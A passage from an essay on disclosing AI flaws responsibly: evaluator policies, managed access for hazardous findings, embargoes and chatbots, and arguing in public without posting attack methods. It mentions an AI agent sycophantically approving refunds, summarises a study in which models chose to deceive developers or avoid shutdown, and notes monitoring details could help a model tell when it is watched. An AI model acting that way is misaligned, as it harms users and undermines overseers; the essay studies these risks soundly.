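- A non-disclosure agreement may override the policy when a developer has given Transluce privileged access.
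- Transluce may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to offer safe harbour. But if Transluce publishes a fixable flaw without notice, it exposes users, who didn't write the company's policy. The exception makes more sense for behavioural flaws, where early publication helps users, than for a jailbreak the developer could block in a day.

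The exception for agreements weakens the policy more. Evaluators with privileged access are well placed to find serious flaws, but they may also have agreed not to discuss them. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. An evaluator could make that promise easier to check by publishing the disclosure terms of each agreement, so that readers know when those terms might be preventing it from discussing a flaw.

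### Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1

AEF-1 is a standard for evaluations by outside organisations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as minimum conditions of access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparent methods. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. With a published policy, a developer can know in advance how an evaluator will handle a vulnerability, and everyone else can check whether the evaluator followed the policy.

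The AI Evaluator Forum published the standard in 2025. The forum's founding members include Transluce, the research organisations METR and RAND, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. Evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, so it doesn't bind a lone critic. A critic can still adopt the same practice by publishing a policy before reporting anything.

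SecureBio's way of applying AEF-1 is particularly useful for flaws that nobody can fix. It decides which hazardous biological material to withhold by using a list of topics that models should refuse, advice from outside experts and governments, or both. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. A redaction about an unfixable flaw may last for decades, so readers need to know whether the argument holds without the missing part.

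### A flaw that fits both classes

Suppose an online shop's AI agent pleases customers by approving refunds it should refuse. Transluce treats this sycophancy as a behavioural flaw. It also meets the three conditions for a security vulnerability, since it lets fraudsters take money and the shop could stop most of the losses by requiring a person to approve large refunds.

Both labels are right because they describe different parts of the finding. The shop's missing approval step has a specific fix, so the critic should report it privately and give the shop a short deadline. The model's tendency to give in has no such fix and affects every business that uses the model, so the critic can warn those businesses straight away, without naming the shop or describing how a customer got the money.

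This could still help a fraudster who reads the warning and starts testing shops. If the model's developer can alert its business customers within a few days, it would be sensible to wait for that before publishing. But a long embargo would protect one shop while leaving all the others exposed.

Two questions settle most such cases better than the label does: is waiting likely to lead to a fix, and would the details help an attacker? If a fix is unlikely, the critic can publish everything now when the details are harmless, or publish the result and restrict the method when they are dangerous. Biologists have tried the second approach at least twice, with very different degrees of success.

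### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* about versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus they had made in the laboratory. These versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person.

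The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both papers and, in December 2011, recommended publishing their general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its main argument was that a pandemic could kill a great many people and nobody could withdraw the details once they were published. The general conclusions were enough to warn governments that the virus might become able to spread between people. Officials planned to give the full papers to scientists with a legitimate need for them.

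Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. They saw no practical way to decide quickly who should receive any withheld details and to keep those people from passing them on. The laboratories that monitor flu in poorer countries had a strong claim to see the details, but the details would not have stayed confidential for long if all of those laboratories had them.

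The advisory board met again at the end of March and reversed itself. After seeing revised papers and hearing more from the researchers, it concluded that the papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse. It also had new evidence that the details could help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and it argued that international cooperation on flu depends on sharing information freely. The members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce that outcome. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

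The reversal isn't good evidence that redaction was wrong in principle. The board changed its estimate of the risks and benefits, which is a sound reason to change a recommendation, but it also had no working system for restricted access. Without one, redaction would have kept the details from the people best able to use them for protection. This made full publication look better than it would have if the board could have limited the details to those people.

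### The weakness in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that this software missed. They reported the weakness privately, helped fix it, and published it in *Science* in October 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
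| October 2023 | The researchers present a first test at a workshop, and a US biosecurity official advises them not to distribute the paper |
| The next ten months or so | They work confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others on patches |
| December 2024 | They release a preprint |
| 2 October 2025 | *Science* publishes the paper, with the sensitive data under managed access |
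| July 2026 | A follow-up study tests the patched software under harder conditions |

In the first test, nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences that the researchers sent to four DNA companies passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. After the repairs, the software caught an average of about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work, according to the *Science* paper.

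The two figures aren't directly comparable. The first test used versions of one toxin, ricin, while the later one covered many proteins and counted only the designs predicted by computer to be most likely to work. The improvement is still clearly large, but roughly 3 in 100 of the most worrying designs got through. The researchers didn't make the dangerous proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

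In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched tools a harder version of the test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. They also cite a separate laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce working proteins that get past the patched software. But they expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, and no alternative is ready for use.

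The repair was therefore good enough to end the embargo, even though it was incomplete and may not last. If the researchers had waited for a permanent fix, DNA companies choosing between screening tools would have had no public evidence of the weakness. People also used the long confidential period to write and install patches, a purpose that an embargo on an unfixable flaw cannot serve.

Before publication, the researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce and build on the work, while some wanted restraint. As a compromise, the researchers published the paper and put the data and code under the control of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Researchers who want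 access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. An expert biosecurity committee reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms.

### What managed access needs

The first requirement is a gatekeeper who is ready before the dispute starts. American officials tried to design a system while two journals were waiting to publish, whereas the DNA researchers had two years. A critic with a dangerous finding about an open-weight model could approach a government institute or an established non-profit, but it should agree to store the material and handle requests before the critic announces that access is available.

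The gatekeeper should also be independent of the people whose work it protects. IBBIS is not fully independent, because the follow-up study lists it as an affiliation and Microsoft paid for the access programme. Someone who suspects the original results are wrong has to request the data from an organisation with ties to the authors. The expert committee reduces this problem, and would reduce it further by publishing how many requests it refused and why.

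Gatekeepers need clear criteria, because with too much discretion they can exclude critics as easily as attackers. Asking for an affiliation is a reasonable way to check someone's identity, but it can shut out capable people who work alone. The terms of use should protect the hazardous details and leave the reader free to say that the study is wrong. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation partly as the freedom to communicate findings without undue influence from whoever provides the infrastructure. By that standard, a reader who needs the gatekeeper's permission to publish a criticism isn't independent.

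The criteria for access can also depend on how dangerous the material is. IBBIS holds its material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains that NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies a similar idea to the tools themselves, restricting access more tightly for riskier ones. Tiers let most readers check a study without seeing the part that would help an attacker most.

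Somebody has to pay for storage, security and reviewers long after a project ends. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment intended to support the programme permanently. The endowment also makes IBBIS more independent than an annual grant would, because Microsoft can't threaten to cancel next year's payment. If IBBIS closes, it plans to pass the material to another trusted organisation. Few individual critics could afford an endowment, so a shared archive for AI findings would probably be more practical than a separate arrangement for each critic.

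Managed access needs an end date, or at least a review date. The IBBIS arrangement allows release when the risks subside, but Wittmann and colleagues expect the defences to weaken, so that may not happen soon. A review every year or two would be better than an open-ended condition. At each review, the gatekeeper would have to explain what harm release would still cause, and keep the restriction only if the explanation was convincing.

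### How managed access fails

A leak becomes more likely as more people read the material and as time passes. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. With 10 readers, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10%. With 50 readers over five years, it is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If each reader's yearly chance is only 0.1%, the five-year figure falls to about 22%. Nobody knows the real rate, but if the material has to stay secret for decades, very few people should have access to the most dangerous tier.

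Managed access also can't stop a skilled group from repeating the work on its own. It withholds a shortcut, so it helps most against attackers who lack the skill or patience to do without one. If the same help is openly available elsewhere, the restriction mainly inconveniences honest researchers, and the gatekeeper should lift it.

A restriction can also be too strict. If a committee takes a year to answer requests or approves only the authors' colleagues, the authors can truthfully say that access is available, but nobody outside their circle checks the finding. Anyone relying on a restricted study should ask how many outsiders have used the data and whether any found mistakes.

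### What a critic can still publish

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several levels of public reporting for evaluators who work inside AI companies. At one level, they disclose only who reviewed which developer, why and when. This would be close to useless for an unfixable flaw, because users wouldn't learn that it exists. At a fuller level, the evaluators publish the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations, but not the detailed evidence. The developer can add a response that lists the recommendations it will adopt, with a date and a responsible person for each. For an unfixable flaw, the response should also list what the developer doesn't intend to fix.

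| Situation | What to publish now | What to restrict | What readers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model gives dangerous help | The affected versions, the type of harm, the measured ability, and the fact that existing copies will stay as they are | The method and the harmful answers | Hosts can add filters, and governments can strengthen defences outside the model |
| A repair stops most attacks | The failure rates before and after, and how the tester measured them | Whatever still gets through | Organisations can add a second check or limit what the system can reach |
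| A model has a behavioural flaw | The full test, with examples | Usually only private information | Users can check the model's answers elsewhere or choose another product |

The critic should describe behavioural flaws in detail. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, recommends maximum transparency by default and enough information for others to repeat the evaluation where feasible. When attackers gain little from a test, publishing it in full is also the easiest way to answer a developer who disputes the result. MLCommons had a stronger reason to withhold its jailbreak prompts, because attackers could use them.

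A warning can be valuable even if many people ignore it. Suppose a behavioural flaw leads users to make 10 harmful mistakes a day, and a public warning would prevent 30% of them. Delaying the warning by 60 days would allow 180 preventable mistakes. If the developer has no repair to make during that time, the delay has no benefit to offset that harm.

The benefit of publishing depends on whether readers can act on the finding. A hospital can do little with the claim that a model is unsafe. If it learns that the model agreed with an incorrect diagnosis in 30 of 100 test conversations when the user seemed confident, it knows which use to stop and what to check before resuming. For a jailbreak in a downloaded model, the readers best able to help may be ones who never run the model, such as a DNA synthesis company that can improve its screening or a software vendor that can patch the programs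 attackers are likely to target.

The critic should be careful about calling a flaw "unfixable", because that is a prediction and the developer may find a repair next month. It is better to write that the developer had no repair as of a certain date, or declined to make one, and to update the warning if that changes. If a repair becomes possible, the critic again has a good reason to give the developer a short period to install it before publishing anything more.

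## Discussing failure modes in open argument, with AI systems among the readers

People argue about AI safety in forum threads, conference talks, peer reviews and chats far more often than in formal reports. Nobody sets an embargo on a forum thread or checks a reply before it appears. A critic who would spend weeks on a report may post the method for breaking a system in five minutes because a stranger said the finding was made up.

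Informal remarks also last. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company, classes forums such as LessWrong and public Discord channels as public outlets and requires staff to assume that anything they post there will remain public permanently.

### Three replies to one claim

Suppose a company says that criminals can't use its chatbot to run scams, because its staff look for suspicious accounts and close them. Three critics disagree.

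The first critic writes that criminals always find a way around safeguards. That is true of nearly every safeguard, so the company can agree without changing anything.

The second writes:

> You are assuming you close an account before its victims lose money. According to your latest report, closing one takes at least nine hours, but most victims pay within two.

The third reply gives the exact requests and timing needed to scam the chatbot and collect the money before staff notice. It proves the same point as the second reply, but readers could also follow it as instructions.

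The second reply is enough because the company's argument depends on timing, and the company's own figures contradict it. The company can show that the figures are wrong, point to another safeguard that acts sooner, or admit that some scams succeed. None of these responses requires the critic to explain how to run a scam. The third reply adds proof that one particular scam works, but the figures on victims already show that scams work.

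A scammer could learn from the second reply that they have nine hours to work with, but the company had already published that figure, and any scammer who had lost an account would know roughly as much. If the company had published nothing, the critic could ask how long it takes to close an account and how soon victims pay. If the company didn't answer, readers could see that its claim had no support, and the critic would have revealed nothing to scammers.

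Showing that an assumption is false sometimes refutes the argument for a claim but not the claim itself. If the company were slow to close accounts but banks stopped all the payments, the chatbot might still be useless to scammers, for a reason the company never gave. Without the figures on victims, the critic could say only that closing accounts doesn't make the chatbot safe.

### Rules for arguing in public

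A critic should argue about the assumption behind a safety claim rather than the method of attack. Most readers can follow that argument without technical knowledge, and it stays relevant after the developer blocks a particular attack. Before posting, the critic should ask whether a competent stranger could carry out the attack from the comment alone. Sometimes naming the assumption practically gives away the method, which makes it an idea hazard. In that case, the critic can report the result and leave the cause for the developer.

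Critics can move the details to a private channel. Under the Linux kernel project's published guide to reporting security bugs, anyone who used AI to find a bug must treat the bug as public but should not post the reproducer, the code that triggers it. The reporter says that a reproducer exists, and the maintainers can ask for it privately. Willy Tarreau, the kernel developer who wrote the project's guidance on AI-assisted reports, asks reporters to test the reproducer thoroughly first, since one that doesn't work casts serious doubt on the report. A critic in a forum can similarly write "I sent the developer a transcript on 3 March", provided that the transcript exists and the result has held up on a second try.

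A large group chat is a poor place to keep a secret. Conjecture calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping one, the chance that all of them do is 21%.

A critic who is dared to prove a claim should not post the method, because the harm would fall on other people and the challenger would lose nothing. But silence looks like bluffing. Conjecture's staff don't volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if asked directly, they should say that they are withholding something and explain why. A critic can add an offer: "I won't post it, because anyone could use it. I'll show it to a tester we both accept." Everyone in the thread can then see whether the challenger refuses.

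A speaker can decide before the talk which questions to answer on stage, where someone is probably recording. A referee may have a good reason to ask for the prompts that produced the failure, but some conferences publish reviews and replies, so the author should send the prompts through the editor.

Critics can avoid helping attackers by not assembling scattered public pieces. Ten old posts may each contain a fragment that is useless by itself, but someone who puts the fragments in order and reports which ones still work saves an attacker the searching and testing. FAR.AI withheld its successful combinations for this reason, although every technique in them was public.

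Conjecture's policy is stricter on this point. Under it, even the news that the company uses a particular published technique to train networks faster is hazardous, because it draws attention to the technique. Critics can't follow that rule, because criticism is meant to draw attention to a failure. The policy also covers only information that would speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), not jailbreaks or other weaknesses. It is still on Conjecture's website, but the company may no longer follow it. Critics can adopt some of its practices, but it isn't a standard for public criticism.

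### How AI changes the audience

A vague hint used to be fairly safe because few readers had the skill to work out the rest. Tim Shephard, who has reported flaws in the cloud software OpenStack, argues that many more people can now find flaws that once required deep knowledge of a project (quoted in Klyver, 2026). Tarreau thinks a determined person could do this even with a small model, more slowly, by running it several times. The critic should therefore ask what a competent stranger could do with both the comment and a good model.

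By that test, the kernel's rule protects users less than it seems to. Tarreau's guidance says AI tools can often write reproducers, so an attacker could probably generate one from the public bug report. Withholding the reproducer still stops people who would run a program they found online but wouldn't bother to make one. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, argues that the more one worries about such opportunists, the more it matters that everyone patches at the same time.

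A chatbot with a search tool may find a forum thread while answering a question, even if the thread is kept out of training data. The main protection is still to leave out the method for breaking the system.

### Whether using a chatbot breaks an embargo

A critic may also leak a flaw by asking a chatbot for help with the report. Jeremy Stanley, who leads the team that handles security reports for OpenStack, raised the problem on the public mailing list oss-security on 28 April 2026, in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Maintainers were using large language models (LLMs) to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If providers trained on those conversations, another customer might be able to learn about the flaw from the model.

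Greg Dahlman thought leaks through training were unlikely to be the main danger, because the list allows embargoes of at most 14 days and training a new model takes much longer. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for such leaks to be the main concern. He worried more about the tools around the model, and quoted the coding company Cursor's description of an agent that could read files without asking for confirmation. He also refuses to put client data on any shared service.

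Jacob Bachmeyer took the strictest view. He would assume that any use of a cloud service breaks an embargo, because a service that holds many reports of unpublished flaws would be a very valuable target for attackers. He had no objection to a model that runs on the maintainer's own computer.

According to Dahlman, most providers collect training data from non-enterprise users who haven't opted out. Stanley had heard from colleagues that under some enterprise licences, providers promise to keep the model from learning from a customer's prompts, or to keep what it learns from reaching other customers. He left open whether providers are honest or competent enough to keep that promise. These are maintainers' summaries, and terms differ between accounts, so a critic has to read the terms for their own account. Even if a provider keeps a promise not to train on prompts, someone could still break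 in, or an agent could read the wrong folder.

Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. That delay gives some protection to a 90-day embargo, but not to a method the critic means to withhold permanently, such as a jailbreak of an open-weight model, because later models will eventually be trained on the discussion.

#### The larger worry: someone else finds it

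The debate soon moved from leaks to rediscovery. Bachmeyer argued that if a model can find a bug for an honest researcher, it can find the same bug for an attacker, so maintainers should treat such bugs as already public. Clemens Lang of Red Hat reported that independent groups using LLMs were finding the same flaws during the embargo period. Greg KH, a kernel maintainer, saw duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

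Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten other groups are searching the same code and each has a 1% chance per day of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it within 7 days is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51%. Within 90 days it is over 99.9%. If the flaw is harder to find, so that each group's daily chance is 0.1%, the chance is about 7% within 7 days and 59% within 90.

Dahlman similarly distinguished a flaw that someone found with a small model on a home computer from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also thought that giving up embargoes would slow maintainers down by turning every report into an emergency.

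Some maintainers have gone further than shortening embargoes. Tarreau merges the fix and releases it quickly, leaving unneeded details out of the public description. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, which packages Linux software for users, objected that this also hides which changes matter for security. In a 6 May message that Tarreau quotes, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug AI finds is public. The Linux 7.1 documentation contains a version of that rule, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*.

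Publishing reports immediately may also discourage people from sending them. ROI AI, Shephard's company, had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack and complained when the project made a serious one public. It wrote that it wouldn't have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. Maintainers who plan to publish reports immediately should warn reporters beforehand.

Stanley's position changed little. He said he would continue to remind colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes, and to be careful with shared AI services when an embargo applies. Debian's developers reached a similar position in an August vote on AI tools. Under the winning option in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors should not disclose embargoed flaws to third-party AI services without explicit authorisation. That option beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. The next three options also had clauses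 to protect embargoed information, so voters who disagreed about AI in general had little reason to disagree about this.

A critic with an unpublished jailbreak can follow the same practice. Pasting the jailbreak into a rival company's chatbot gives it to a company outside the embargo. The affected developer's own chatbot is no substitute for a report, because it's possible that no one will read the conversation. A chatbot can improve the wording of a public summary without seeing the jailbreak prompt, and a local model is safer for any text that includes the prompt.

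### Whether writing about bad AI makes AI worse

Some people worry that public discussion of AI failures will teach later models to fail in the same ways. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small language models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

There were four versions:

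- One trained on ordinary web text.
- Another trained on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines. The filter flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage.
- A third trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly.
- The last had a similar number of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced the same situations and behaved well.

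The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. A bad action might be deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources and involved situations that the synthetic documents covered. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

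| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models' choices. But the extra stories of bad AI raised the rate by only 6 percentage points in the situations they covered, and not at all in the others. The extra stories of good AI had a much larger effect than filtering did.

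The models were then trained further to be helpful and safe. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. The result depended on timing, however, because some models that received the bad stories late in training were still worse afterwards.

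The results come from models far weaker than current ones choosing between two written options, so they don't show what a capable AI agent would do. The researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to measure random variation, and they left out several kinds of later training that leading developers use. The filter also removed science fiction along with technical safety writing, so it's unclear from the results how much of the effect came from critics.

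This study gives an individual critic little reason to keep quiet. The bad stories added about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly four million posts of a thousand words each, and had a modest effect. Developers are better placed to act on the finding, since they can add good examples to the training text without asking anyone to stop writing about bad ones.

### Keeping some safety writing out of training data

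The argument for excluding specific technical details from training data is stronger. Tice and colleagues think that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. They cite earlier work in which careful filtering left models ignorant of a targeted technical subject. Such a narrow exclusion could keep a test or monitoring system useful for longer.

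However, a model trained without safety writing may be worse at recognising the problems such writing describes. Many of the good stories in the experiment described an AI system considering a bad action and rejecting it, so a filter that removed every mention of bad actions would remove those stories too. Researchers also use models for safety work, and a model trained without accounts of past failures is less useful to them. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers add good examples, put accounts of misbehaviour in context and filter out only especially harmful material.

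An author who wants to keep a page out of AI training data can add a marker string, a long random sequence used to request that developers exclude any document containing it. Benchmark creators do this with their test questions. The string works only if a developer searches for it and chooses to drop the page, and the author usually can't see whether either happened. Someone who quotes the page may also leave out the string, so the copy could enter the training data even if the developer excludes the original.

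Asking a model to complete the string is only a partial check. A model that can do so has probably seen the string, though perhaps on a page *about* marker strings, and one that can't may still have trained on the page without memorising it. A marker takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including in a test set or a detailed account of a monitoring system. It doesn't justify publishing something that would otherwise be too dangerous, because human readers and search tools can still use the page.

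### The case against restraint

The strongest objection to these rules is that they favour people who already have influence. Readers tend to believe a well-known researcher who writes "I've sent the details to the developer", but they may assume an unknown student who writes the same sentence is bluffing. The student also may not know anyone who could act as a tester. Posting a working demonstration would remove that disadvantage. Company employees can also discuss the details with colleagues, while outsiders have to argue without those details.

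Withholding details also slows learning. Stanley listed wider help from the community as a reason to publish reports immediately, because a few overworked coordinators can't fix everything in private. Conjecture acknowledges, even in a policy meant to protect secrets, that asking many people about one's work helps a lot and that most ideas are valuable only because people share them. If critics describe every failure in general terms, several groups may spend months rediscovering the same one.

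The objection is right about behavioural flaws and harmless demonstrations, which the critic should usually publish in full. For dangerous methods, the objection is stronger against some of the rules than others.

Challenging the assumption behind a safety claim holds up best in public debate. An unknown student can point to a nine-hour delay in a company's report as effectively as a professor can, and readers can check it without trusting either of them.

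Moving details to a private channel is reasonable only if someone answers there. If nobody does, the critic can say so in the thread. The critic should also be free to publish the result, with the failure rate and the date of the report, even if the developer doesn't think it matters.

If people must not answer dares to prove a dangerous finding in public, anyone who demands proof should accept a fair private test. Forums could help by keeping a list of people willing to run these tests for strangers.

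The rule against combining public information needs the most narrowing, because literature reviews do that and defenders need them. A critic can still list published works on a weakness and explain what they have in common. The rule should cover only a tested combination that works on a current system, and only when that system could seriously help someone do harm.
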